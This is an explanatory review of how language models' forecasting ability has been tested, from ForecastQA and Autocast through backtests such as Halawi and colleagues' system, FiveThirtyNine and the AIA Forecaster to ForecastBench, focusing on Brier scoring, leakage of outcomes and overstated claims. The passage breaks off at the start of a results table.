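# Testing whether language models can forecast events: from ForecastQA to Autocast, ForecastBench and LLM forecasting systems

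## Tests built from past events: ForecastQA and Autocast

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with fixed rules and a date for deciding the answer. One example is whether North Korea would launch a missile with a range of at least 10,000 km before 1 January 2023. A question resolves when its answer becomes known and someone records it. Thousands of people answer such questions in tournaments and on online platforms, usually with a probability, and the platforms combine these probabilities into a crowd forecast. Since 2020 researchers have put the same kind of question to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. They do this partly because good human forecasters are scarce and can only read so much news in a day, so most questions that a government or a company might care about never get a careful forecast.

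The cleanest way to test forecasting would be to ask a model about next year and wait. That is slow, and it takes many questions, because one event that happens is consistent with a forecast of 60% and also with one of 90%. The first datasets avoided the wait by using past events. Such a test measures forecasting only if the model has no access to the outcome. Researchers call it leakage when the model does have access, which can happen in two ways. The model may have read about the event in training, if its training text runs past the date of the question. Or the testers may accidentally supply the answer through retrieval, which means finding news articles or other documents and giving them to the model with the question.

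Tests can score forecasts in several ways. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer given the highest probability was correct. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

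Suppose there are ten events, and seven of them happen. Ana says 70% every time and Ben says 99% every time. Both lean towards yes on all ten, so both have an accuracy of 70%. Ana's Brier score is 0.21, the average of seven squared errors of 0.09 and three of 0.49. Ben's is 0.29, because his squared error is almost 1 on each of the three events that don't happen. He would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Ana is also perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster with worse calibration can still get a better Brier score. Cleo says 90% for the seven events that happen and 10% for the three that don't. Her calibration is slightly off, since all of her 90% events happened, but her Brier score is 0.01 because, unlike Ana, she could tell the events apart.

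### ForecastQA

*FORECASTQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Southern California, was the first dataset to test whether a language model could forecast news events from text. It contains 10,392 questions based on news from 2019. A little over half are yes/no questions, and the rest offer four answers. Every question has a timestamp, and a model may see only articles from before it, as if the question had been asked the day before. The article that gives the answer came out on or after the timestamp. For example, one question is whether primary schools in Europe would admit unvaccinated children around September 2019, and the model may see only articles published up to 31 August.

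The team first gathered 509,776 English-language articles from 21 news sources, covering 2015 to 2019. They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write the questions. The team asked each worker to imagine that an article from 2019 had just come out and to write a question that people could have guessed at, but not answered with certainty, on any earlier day. The worker marked the right answer and the sentence that proved it, included a time phrase such as "in September 2019" in the question, and invented the wrong answers if it was multiple-choice. By default, the question's timestamp was the first day of the month in which the article appeared.

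Three other workers voted on whether someone with the relevant earlier articles could make an educated guess at each question, and whether those articles or general knowledge would settle the answer with certainty. A question needed a yes on the first point and a no on the second, and 31% failed. Some weak questions still passed. The examples in Jin and colleagues' paper include who would host the 2020 Olympics, although Olympic officials had picked Tokyo in 2013, and how old the tennis player Coco Gauff would be in July 2019, which could be calculated from her birth date.

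The models were versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT turns a passage into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns to pick an answer from them. For each question, a keyword search retrieved ten permitted articles. BERT processed each article together with the question and a candidate answer, and another component combined the ten results, in one variant by taking them in date order. The best model combined this system with a second BERT that was given only the question and the candidate answers. It was right 60.1% of the time, against 37.8% for random guessing. But BERT without any articles was right 57.6% of the time, so the articles raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

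Two further checks help explain why it was worth so little. The team broke the date rule and gave a smaller BERT the article each question came from. Its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 76.9%, and it reached 84.4% with only the decisive sentence. So even a modest model could recognise most of the answers once they were in print. The remaining errors could be due to the model or the questions, and this check can't separate the two. The team also read fifty of the best model's mistakes. In 28% of them, the search had fetched the wrong articles. For example, when asked what sort of $60 billion package Angela Merkel's government would support, the model received an article about Merkel's health and chose health care. In another 24%, the articles were relevant but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

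Jin and colleagues preferred BERT to newer models such as RoBERTa and ALBERT, whose training data included text from after January 2019, when the earliest timestamps fall, and so might have included some of the answers. They reported the newer models' results only in an appendix, where RoBERTa scored 61.3%, above the best main result. That score could reflect better forecasting or answers in the training data, though ALBERT's training data might also have included answers, and it did considerably worse than BERT.

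For a human comparison, seven computer science graduate students who had not helped write the questions answered 150 of them from the test set. Their majority vote was right 71.2% of the time when they had the same ten articles as the models, and 79.4% of the time when they could use Google Search limited to articles from before the timestamp. The 19-point gap between humans and models in the paper's abstract uses the second figure. With equal information, the gap is 11 points.

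Neither figure deserves much weight, because the students answered after the events. They were told to ignore what they knew about the outcome and to skip a question if they couldn't, and on average they skipped 28.3% of the questions. A person who half remembers a headline may not notice its influence on their answer, which would push the human score up. Skipping also changed the set of questions, since people remember prominent events, and nobody measured whether those are easier or harder to foresee than the rest. A majority vote also pools several people's judgement, which usually improves accuracy.

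### What accuracy concealed

Jin and colleagues reported Brier scores for the models but not for the students, and the models' ranking changes on this measure. Their formula adds up the squared error over every possible answer. On a yes/no question, the errors on "yes" and "no" are the same size, so the sum is twice the Brier score defined above, which most later work on machine forecasting uses. A constant 50% forecast therefore scores 0.5 in their table, and halving their yes/no scores makes them comparable with later ones.

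| Yes/no questions in ForecastQA | Accuracy | Brier score as published | Halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 50% (calculated) | – | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Random baseline | 48.6% | 0.684 | 0.342 |
| BiDAF++, an older reading model | 51.7% | 0.478 | 0.239 |
| Large BERT, no articles | 67.3% | 0.447 | 0.224 |
| Large BERT with articles and encoded dates | 70.0% | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Integrated BERT, the most accurate model | 70.3% | 0.537 | 0.269 |

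On the yes/no questions, the most accurate model got a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%. It picked the right side seven times in ten, but gave its wrong answers too much probability. BiDAF++ got a better Brier score even though it picked the right side barely more often than chance. A variant of BERT had practically the same accuracy as the most accurate model, 70.0%, and a far better Brier score than either. Of the fifteen models in the table of main results, eight scored worse than a constant 50%.

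This is easy to miss, because the published table has no row for a constant 50%. Its random baseline scores 0.684, about what you would get from probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and every model beats that. The best Brier score over all questions, both yes/no and multiple-choice, came from the large BERT model that saw no articles, so access to the news did not improve the best score.

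### Autocast

Two years later, a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to replace ForecastQA. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected that crowdworkers without forecasting experience had written its questions, and that many of the questions were nonsensical or ambiguous. One example was how many people "the Representative of an internet" would speak to by September 2019. They also objected that the human baseline was measured after the events had taken place.

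The objection to the baseline is clearly right. The objection to the questions is believable, but its extent is unknown, because Zou and colleagues write that "a high percentage" of the questions have these problems without giving a number. Checkers had already filtered out 31% of the questions, but they voted on whether people could guess at a question and whether it was still open, and a confusing question can pass both tests.

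The Autocast dataset has 6,707 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, three public forecasting tournaments. Experienced forecasters wrote the questions, with background text and detailed rules for resolving them. Some are true/false or multiple-choice, and others ask for a number or a date, such as when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen. Just under half had not resolved when the dataset came out, and the test excludes those. Each question also comes with the history of its crowd forecast from opening to closing, so models are compared with people who made their forecasts before they could know the answer.

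The team compiled more than 200GB of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by date, to stand in for what those people could have read. They used questions that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 for training and later ones for the test. A random split, the normal practice in machine learning, would have leaked answers. For example, a training question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus bill reveals the answer to a test question about whether Donald Trump will win the 2020 election. The team also added a negated version of each true/false question, so that a model could not score well by always giving the more common answer. Random guessing on these questions therefore gets 50%.

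Their two main models both search the news but use it differently. FiD Static takes the ten most relevant articles from the whole period in which a question was open. In FiD, or "Fusion-in-Decoder", a language model called T5 encodes each article separately with the question, and its decoder then uses all ten encodings at once to produce an answer. The model learns only from the final outcomes of the training questions.

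FiD Temporal works through a question day by day, using the most relevant article for each day. The already trained FiD Static model converts each article into a numerical summary. The summaries go in sequence to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, which makes a new forecast every day. Its training target for each day is the average of the crowd's forecast that day and the eventual outcome. For example, when the crowd's forecast is 60%, the target is 80% if the event later happens and 30% if it doesn't. The idea was that the crowd changes its forecast for good reasons when news comes in, and that a model could learn from those changes as well as from the outcome.

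On true/false questions, the largest FiD Static was the best model, with 65.4% accuracy. T5 of the same size, without any articles, reached 60.0%. The largest FiD Temporal reached 62.9%, so the daily crowd forecasts do not seem to have helped on these questions. The human crowd reached 92.4%. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd was right 81.0% of the time, while neither FiD model reached 37%.

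The crowd's 92.4% accuracy is a poor guide to how accurately people forecast further ahead, because Zou and colleagues scored the crowd on its last forecast before each question closed. Many questions resolve just after they close, so by then an election may be nearly decided, or a deadline may be a day away with no sign of the event in question. This does not make the comparison with the models unfair, since the models could also use news up to the close. In the group's plot of questions that stayed open for at least two months, the crowd improved steadily as the resolution date approached. A later test on other questions, which used crowd forecasts from several earlier dates, put the crowd's accuracy at 77.0%.

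Accuracy also does not show FiD Temporal's one strength, its calibration. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues report calibration error, roughly the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. It was 40% for the largest FiD Static, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd. Training on the crowd's daily forecasts had made the model much less overconfident but no more accurate. The main table omits this improvement because it reports only accuracy for true/false and multiple-choice questions.

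Autocast was a step back from ForecastQA in this respect. ForecastQA reported Brier scores alongside accuracy in its main table, and left out models whose training data might have leaked answers. Autocast had much better questions and a proper record of human forecasts, and its T5 models were trained on text from before 2020, so they had not seen the answers. The field's progress toward probabilistic scoring and tests without leakage was uneven.

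### The prize competition and Autocast++

The benchmark soon had a competition with $625,000 in prizes, according to the ML Safety Newsletter. The organisers, under the name Autocast, opened a warm-up phase on 14 September 2022 and set the end for 17 April 2023. Halfway through, a forum user, hrosspet (2022), asked in *Source of funding* whether the sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, had received funds from the crypto exchange FTX, which had just collapsed. The organisers replied that they were still waiting for a funding decision from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and that the Center would pay for a $125,000 round if necessary.

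No machine learning system in the competition came near the human forecasters. That result is now dated. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a later benchmark, published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts.

*AUTOCAST++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) is the best-documented improvement on Autocast itself. It keeps the FiD Static design but changes its input. The system starts with fifty articles from a keyword search. GPT-3, a larger language model from OpenAI, rates each article's relevance to the question several times on a scale from 0 to 4, and the system averages the ratings. It multiplies the average by a recency score, based on how quickly crowd accuracy tends to rise around the time the article appeared while a question is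 open. GPT-3 then writes short summaries of the ten highest-scoring articles, which go to the forecasting model.

The largest version reached 67.9% on true/false questions, two and a half points above FiD Static, and 44.1% on multiple-choice questions, compared with FiD Static's 35.8%. The smallest version, with 0.2 billion parameters, got 66.7% on true/false questions, beating the largest FiD Static, which has 2.8 billion. Yan and colleagues also added their parts one at a time and found that most of the gain came from re-ranking and summarizing the articles. In the small model, these two steps together raised true/false accuracy from 62.0% to 65.5%. An extra training term that tied the model to the crowd's past forecasts raised it only to 62.5% when added alone, and made no difference to true/false accuracy in the full system.

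It is unclear how much of that gain comes from forecasting. To illustrate their retrieval, Yan and colleagues use a question about how many Atlantic hurricanes would reach Category 4 or above between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The most useful article their system found is dated 29 November. It looks back on a season that was nearly over and mentions two Category 5 hurricanes, and the right answer is two. Autocast's rules permit this because the article came out before the question closed. With one day left, though, the task is mostly reading, and the system favours such articles because its recency score rises towards the closing date. ForecastQA was meant to be stricter, as its checkers were supposed to reject any question that earlier articles already settled.

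Like the ForecastQA team before them, Yan and colleagues did not test newer models as forecasters, because the training data might have included text from after mid-2021 that revealed the outcomes. The caution was sound, but it excluded the strongest models of 2023. Any fixed set of past questions has this problem once the events it covers fall before models' knowledge cut-offs (the dates after which their training data is supposed to contain no text). Researchers could collect more recent questions and start again, or they could ask only about events whose outcome nobody yet knew, as *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) did.

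## Backtests after the knowledge cut-off: the Halawi system and its successors

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the quicker option of collecting newer questions. Their study is a backtest, meaning a test on questions that have already resolved, in which the model may use only information from before the outcome. Their strongest model, a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, had a knowledge cut-off of April 2023. They tested it only on questions that opened on or after 1 June 2023, which let them use a current model whose training data, in principle, did not contain the answers.

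The test set has 914 yes/no questions from three forecasting sites (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and INFER) and two prediction markets (Polymarket and Manifold). On prediction markets, people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the crowd forecast. Another 4,602 questions, all resolved before June 2023, were used for training and tuning.

### Five dates per question

The system forecasts each question up to five times, on simulated dates between the question's opening and its official closing date, using only articles published by each date. The dates are closer together near the start because questions are often most active just after they open. If a question is open for D days, the kth date falls (D − 1)^(k/5) days after the opening. For a 70-day question, the dates fall roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after the opening. The team averages the Brier scores over each question's dates,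 and then over all questions.

Many questions resolve before they officially close. One, on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023, opened on 17 April and resolved on 20 April. In such cases the team drops the dates that fall after the resolution, which removes 14% of the dates on average.

Spreading all five dates over the time the question was actually open would leak the answer, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolves early only if the answer is yes. If the window is 70 days and the event happens on day 10, all five forecasts would fall in the first ten days, whereas a question that resolved "no" would have forecasts spread over all 70. An early date would therefore be evidence that the answer is yes. Every "yes" question would also get a forecast just before the event, when the news often makes the outcome clearest.

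### From question to probability

A language model first splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for both the original question and the sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries cover polls, while those from the sub-questions cover campaign finances and the state of the economy. The system runs the queries on two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low-rated articles. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest, and the system passes the fifteen most relevant summaries to the forecasting model.

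GPT-4 follows a "scratchpad", a prompt that sets out the steps of its reasoning. It restates the question, adds background from its training, lists reasons for yes and for no, and weighs them to reach a first probability. It then checks that forecast for over- or underconfidence, partly by considering how often similar events have happened before. Three different scratchpad prompts produce three forecasts, and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned (trained further) for this task produces three more. The final answer is the trimmed mean of the six, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

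For the fine-tuning, the team had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 write 73,632 pieces of reasoning about the training questions, each ending in a probability. They kept only those whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the crowd's. That rule alone would teach the model overconfidence, because if the crowd says 60% and the event happens, a forecast of 99% beats the crowd however bad the reasoning was. So the team also discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, which in this example leaves those between 60% and 75%. They then averaged each remaining probability with the crowd's to set the probability the model would learn to give. This left 13,253 examples, and the team had the budget to train on only the 6,000 most recent.

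### How close it came to the crowd

| Forecaster | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 14 unaided models | 0.208 |
| System without retrieval or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system averaged, with four times the weight on the crowd | 0.146 |

The system closed about half of the gap between the best unaided model and the crowd. Most of the gain came from retrieving news articles, which improved the score by 0.020. Fine-tuning improved it by 0.007, and the elaborate prompting made almost no difference on its own. In ForecastQA, by contrast, articles had barely helped.

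The system still trails the crowd by 0.030, ten times the standard error of either score (0.003), a measure of how far chance typically moves a result. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems and declares that interest, praised the study in *contra papers claiming superhuman ai forecasting* but objected to its framing. Halawi and colleagues had called a lead of more than 0.02 over constant 50% forecasts "a large margin", yet they described a system 0.03 behind the crowd as near it. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's improved on the crowd's score by 0.003, about one standard error.

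Halawi and colleagues also wrote that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". They used their tuning questions to find the conditions where it did best, then applied those conditions to the test questions. When the crowd's forecast lay between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240 (standard errors 0.004 and 0.003), which is a tie. When they also required an early forecast date and at least five relevant articles, the scores were 0.240 and 0.247 (standard errors 0.005 and 0.004). They called this lead significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two, and they acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small because the questions are not independent. On the tuning questions, the system's lead when the crowd was unsure had been much bigger, 0.199 against 0.246, so much of that advantage was probably luck.

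All these scores are close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. That is to be expected, since even a perfectly calibrated crowd scores between 0.21 and 0.25 when its forecasts lie between 30% and 70%. The selection rule also depends on the crowd's forecast. People could use it to decide when to ask the system for a second opinion, but it can't be applied to questions that no crowd has forecast.

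Halawi and colleagues compared their system's accuracy of 71.5% with the 65.4% that the best model reached on Autocast. They argued that their questions were also harder, since the crowd got 77.0% of them right, compared with over 92% on Autocast. But Autocast used only the crowd's last forecasts, so the crowd may have scored lower on the new questions just because it was forecasting further ahead.

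The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Autocast balanced yes and no answers by adding negated copies of questions, whereas Halawi and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions, most of which resolve "no". Accuracy also depends on the mix of platforms. Halawi and colleagues' system was right on 80.3% of Metaculus questions and 63.6% of Manifold questions, a far bigger difference than the six points between the two studies. The system is very likely better than Autocast's models, but we can't tell by how much from the two studies' overall accuracy figures.

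### How backtests go wrong

All of this assumes the system had no access to the outcomes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways that assumption can fail.

A model's training data may include events after its stated cut-off. Halawi and colleagues checked for this by asking their two main models about twenty major events from June to September 2023, and neither could answer any of the questions. Such a check can miss information that a model has learned. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cut-off of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues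 recommend leaving a few months between the stated cut-off and the test questions, or counting from the model's release date instead. Halawi and colleagues left about one month after the stated cut-off.

Search is the bigger problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before the opening date of each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page gave away the answer. For example, a search about North Korean missile tests, limited to pages from before November 2021, returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December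 2023.

They then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer. It scored 0.242 when given only pages that leaked nothing, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 when given only pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself. A real system would retrieve a mixture of both, so the difference is closer to a worst case than a typical effect. The same model judged which pages leaked, although its ratings agreed well with human checkers' ratings.

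Even if edited pages are removed, later information can still leak into search results, because today's search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Hindsight can also shape the choice of questions. Halawi and colleagues' test set contains only questions that had resolved by early 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve that early only if the answer was yes, so anyone who knows how the set was chosen can answer it without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had this flaw. When researchers write questions from later news reports, they can produce questions that nobody would have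 thought to ask in advance. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

Nobody has measured how much leakage helped Halawi and colleagues' system. Its prompt gave the simulated date, which makes the Sudan shortcut harder to use, and the audit of Google's search filter did not cover the news services the system relied on. Leakage would mostly make the system look more accurate, so the finding that it trailed the crowd is fairly safe, though the size of the gap is less certain.

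### FiveThirtyNine

Leakage matters more when a system is claimed to have caught up with human forecasters. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, which had sponsored the Autocast competition, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the bot as GPT-4o with a search tool and a carefully written prompt. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), effectively tied with the crowd's 87.0%. Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because they considered crowds mostly superhuman.

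Other forecasters soon objected. In the forum thread *ai forecasting bots incoming*, a commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of a test question, limiting the results to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code did check when pages were last updated, but doubted that those dates were reliable. Another commenter quoted Halawi, who had run the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 on these questions and the crowd scored 0.141. Halawi had also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a question in the dataset.

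Halawi's test was informal, and one reader wanted someone else to repeat it before trusting it. But even on the original questions, the bot's lead over the crowd depended on an adjustment, so the backtest does not support calling it "superhuman". According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, the bot's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It improved to 0.0934 only after Platt scaling, a formula that can push probabilities away from 50%, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts.

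### The AIA Forecaster

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) made a similar claim with much better evidence. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten copies of a model on each question. Each copy chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds, whereas Halawi and colleagues' system wrote all its queries in advance. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. It replaces the average of their forecasts only when it is highly confident in its correction. Finally, Platt scaling moves a forecast of 70% to about 81% and one of 30% to about 19%. This counteracts a tendency to hedge towards 50%, which Halawi and colleagues had also noticed in their system.

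The main backtest used 498 questions from ForecastBench that superforecasters had answered in 2024. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, a difference that could be due to chance. The average of the ten copies scored 0.1140, and the supervisor improved it to 0.1125. The final scaling, which uses no knowledge of the world, then moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead. Alur and colleagues made the comparison fairer than FiveThirtyNine's by trying the same scaling on the superforecasters' forecasts. The system stayed ahead even with the setting that suited the humans best.

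The team also measured leakage, meaning search results that revealed something from after the forecast date. A language model flagged suspicious results, and the team checked 502 results by hand, estimating that about 1.65% of all results leaked. Removing every flagged result changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 in a version of the system without the last two steps. This is good evidence that leakage did not drive the system's performance, though the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 leaks found by hand.

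On another set of questions, leakage made a system appear to beat the market. Alur and colleagues built this set from 322 busy prediction markets, with five forecast dates for each. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258, worse than the market price at 0.1106. With gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, it scored 0.1076, better than the market. The team then found that 17% of this version's news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called the result "a mirage".

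This set also has the flaw that Halawi and colleagues warned about, because its forecast dates are counted back from the day each market actually resolved, and one of the five dates is always the day before resolution. The market price gets the same advantage, so comparing the forecasts with it may still be fair, but the scores are probably better than they would be on dates fixed in advance.

A small live test avoided these problems. In August 2025 the system forecast markets that were still open, and 64 of them closed by 26 August, within eleven days of the first forecasts. The system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, but with 64 questions this difference is too small to mean much. Without search the system scored 0.3609, far worse than forecasting 50% every time. The test covers only the very near future.

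### Frozen copies of the web

One way to stop search results from changing is to save the web pages when the question is written. FutureSearch did this in Bench to the Future (2025), which had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of saved pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 pages for each. A third edition has 1,907 questions, according to FutureSearch.

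Because the pages stay the same, researchers can rerun a test and change one thing at a time. In the second edition, the best single agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131 when it did its own research. When Liptay and colleagues gave it a fixed set of research summaries instead, its score worsened to 0.153, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the same summaries. So Claude's lead came from finding better information. A live test could hardly separate research from judgement, because the available news would change between runs.

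Even with a frozen copy of the web, however, a model can have later information from its training data. Liptay and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cut-off of January 2026, seemed to have information that nobody could have had in October 2025. The questions were only about six months old at the time of the report.

A frozen collection also limits an agent to pages saved in advance. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore proposes filtering live search results, so that agents can search as they would in normal use. *FutureSim* (2026) instead uses a fixed archive of 7.36 million news articles, because its developers found faults in the date filters of outside search services. Agents can search about 7.12 million of the articles from the start, and the rest become available over 88 simulated days. *Benchmarking Forecasting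 Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines an archive with the live web and lets researchers generate new questions as models' cut-offs advance. Its agents can find more than a frozen collection would hold, but the soundness of the test depends on how well the live pages are filtered.

### Training on outcomes, and Cassi's system

Researchers can also train models on resolved questions. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many forecasts about past events, receives a reward for each according to the outcome, and becomes more likely to reason in the ways that earned high rewards. Unlike a reward based on accuracy, one based on the Brier score favours honest probabilities in the long run.

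The harder problem is that the model may learn what happened instead of how to forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then on who won the primaries before it, when the first answer gives away much of the second. Training in date order prevents this, but then the model has always trained on events up to just before each question, so it only practises short-range forecasting. When they wrote in mid-2025, the best systems still relied mostly on general models with no special training in forecasting. That has begun to change. Torchcast, a 2026 entrant on ForecastBench, combines commercial models with models trained in-house, though its design is proprietary.

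Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard in July 2026, has much the same structure as Halawi and colleagues'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts. The clearest change is in the last step, where another language model studies their reasoning and gives the final probability, whereas Halawi and colleagues' system took a trimmed mean of the forecasts. Alur and colleagues had found that a step like this made forecasts worse than a plain average unless the final model could run its own searches.

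The Institute does not report scores for the separate steps, so it is unclear how much Cassi's design contributes. Better language models may account for much of the progress. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the research and prompt the same, the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129, a slightly larger gain than Halawi and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

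## Questions with no answer yet: how ForecastBench works and what it first found

Fixed sets of past questions go out of date as models' knowledge cut-offs advance, as Halawi and colleagues' set had by late 2024. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that stated cut-offs are also unreliable, partly because later stages of training may add newer information. They also note that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy and can tune a model to a fixed set of questions in ways that outsiders find hard to detect.

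ForecastBench avoids these problems by scoring only forecasts made before the outcome exists. Developers therefore can't tune a system to the answers, though they can still tune it to the kinds of questions ForecastBench uses.

### One round

Every night, a program updates a bank of questions from nine sources. Four of the sources are prediction markets or forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Their questions are called market questions. One is whether the Cavendish banana will make up less than half of the world's banana exports in any year before 2035.

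The other five sources are ACLED (which counts protests and armed conflicts), FRED (economic statistics), DBnomics, Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. The program makes dataset questions by filling templates with their data. For example, will the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, be higher on a given date than on the day the forecasts are due? In 2024 the bank held 6,435 questions, half of them from ACLED, so the program draws equal numbers from each source.

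The 2024 paper describes rounds of 1,000 questions held every two weeks. Half are single questions, and half are combination questions, which pair two single questions from the same source. For each pair, the model must give the probability that both events happen, that only the first does, that only the second does, and that neither does.

A market question needs one forecast, and a pair of market questions needs four. A dataset question needs eight, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead, and a pair of dataset questions needs 32. Each model therefore makes 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32), or 11,250, forecasts per round, according to the *ForecastBench* conference slides (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

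The program draws the questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. AI teams receive them only 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time for anyone to answer 1,000 questions by hand. The program also records a freeze value for each question when it draws it. For a market question this is the crowd forecast on that day, and for a dataset question it is the latest figure, such as 17.95°C at Abbeville.

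The design has changed since. By October 2025, each round had 500 questions, half market and half dataset, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which doesn't mention combination questions. The benchmark now had two leaderboards, a baseline one for models without tools or market forecasts and a tournament one where outside teams can use any method. New entries appear after 50 days, with scores adjusted for the difficulty of the questions they answered. By July 2026, a preliminary leaderboard also ranked new entries on dataset questions after about ten days. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a new survey of superforecasters for that autumn, along with questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no.

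### Scoring before the answer is known

Dataset questions resolve as each date arrives, but some market questions stay open for years. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a forecaster says 70% and the crowd now says 60%, the squared error is 0.01. It becomes 0.09 if the event later happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Provisional scores are therefore usually much better than final ones. They also favour forecasters who agree with the crowd, since anyone who spots the crowd's mistake gets no credit until the crowd moves or the question resolves.

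Under the 2024 rules, ForecastBench replaced missing forecasts on market questions with the crowd forecast from the due date, and missing forecasts on dataset questions with 50%. Karger and colleagues admitted that the first rule might look too generous, but they didn't want teams to benefit from copying forecasts from the market websites. The rule could have rewarded a model for skipping hard questions, though the top models answered everything. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, missing forecasts now count as 50%, and a model must answer 95% of the questions to be ranked.

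The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score. For the superforecasters in the first round, it was (0.118 + 0.074) / 2 = 0.096. The dataset score came from 422 forecasts and the market score from only 76, so each market forecast counted about five and a half times as much as each dataset forecast. Weighting all 498 forecasts equally would give 0.111, which is probably why the backtest of the AIA Forecaster gave the superforecasters a score of 0.1110.

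Under these rules, an entry could do fairly well without forecasting anything. Karger and colleagues included a dummy entry that submitted the crowd forecast on market questions and 50% on dataset questions. It came 17th on the full set of 1,000 questions, ahead of GPT-4o when it wasn't given freeze values.

### The first human comparison

For the round due on 21 July 2024, the team recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer 200 of the single questions. Each member of the public answered 20 in a one-hour survey, so each question got about 49 answers. The superforecasters had nine days. They started with 20 questions each, and halfway through they could read one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. They made about eight forecasts per question. The team scored each group's median forecast, using dataset questions with horizons of up to 180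 days.

| Forecaster | Dataset | Market | Overall |
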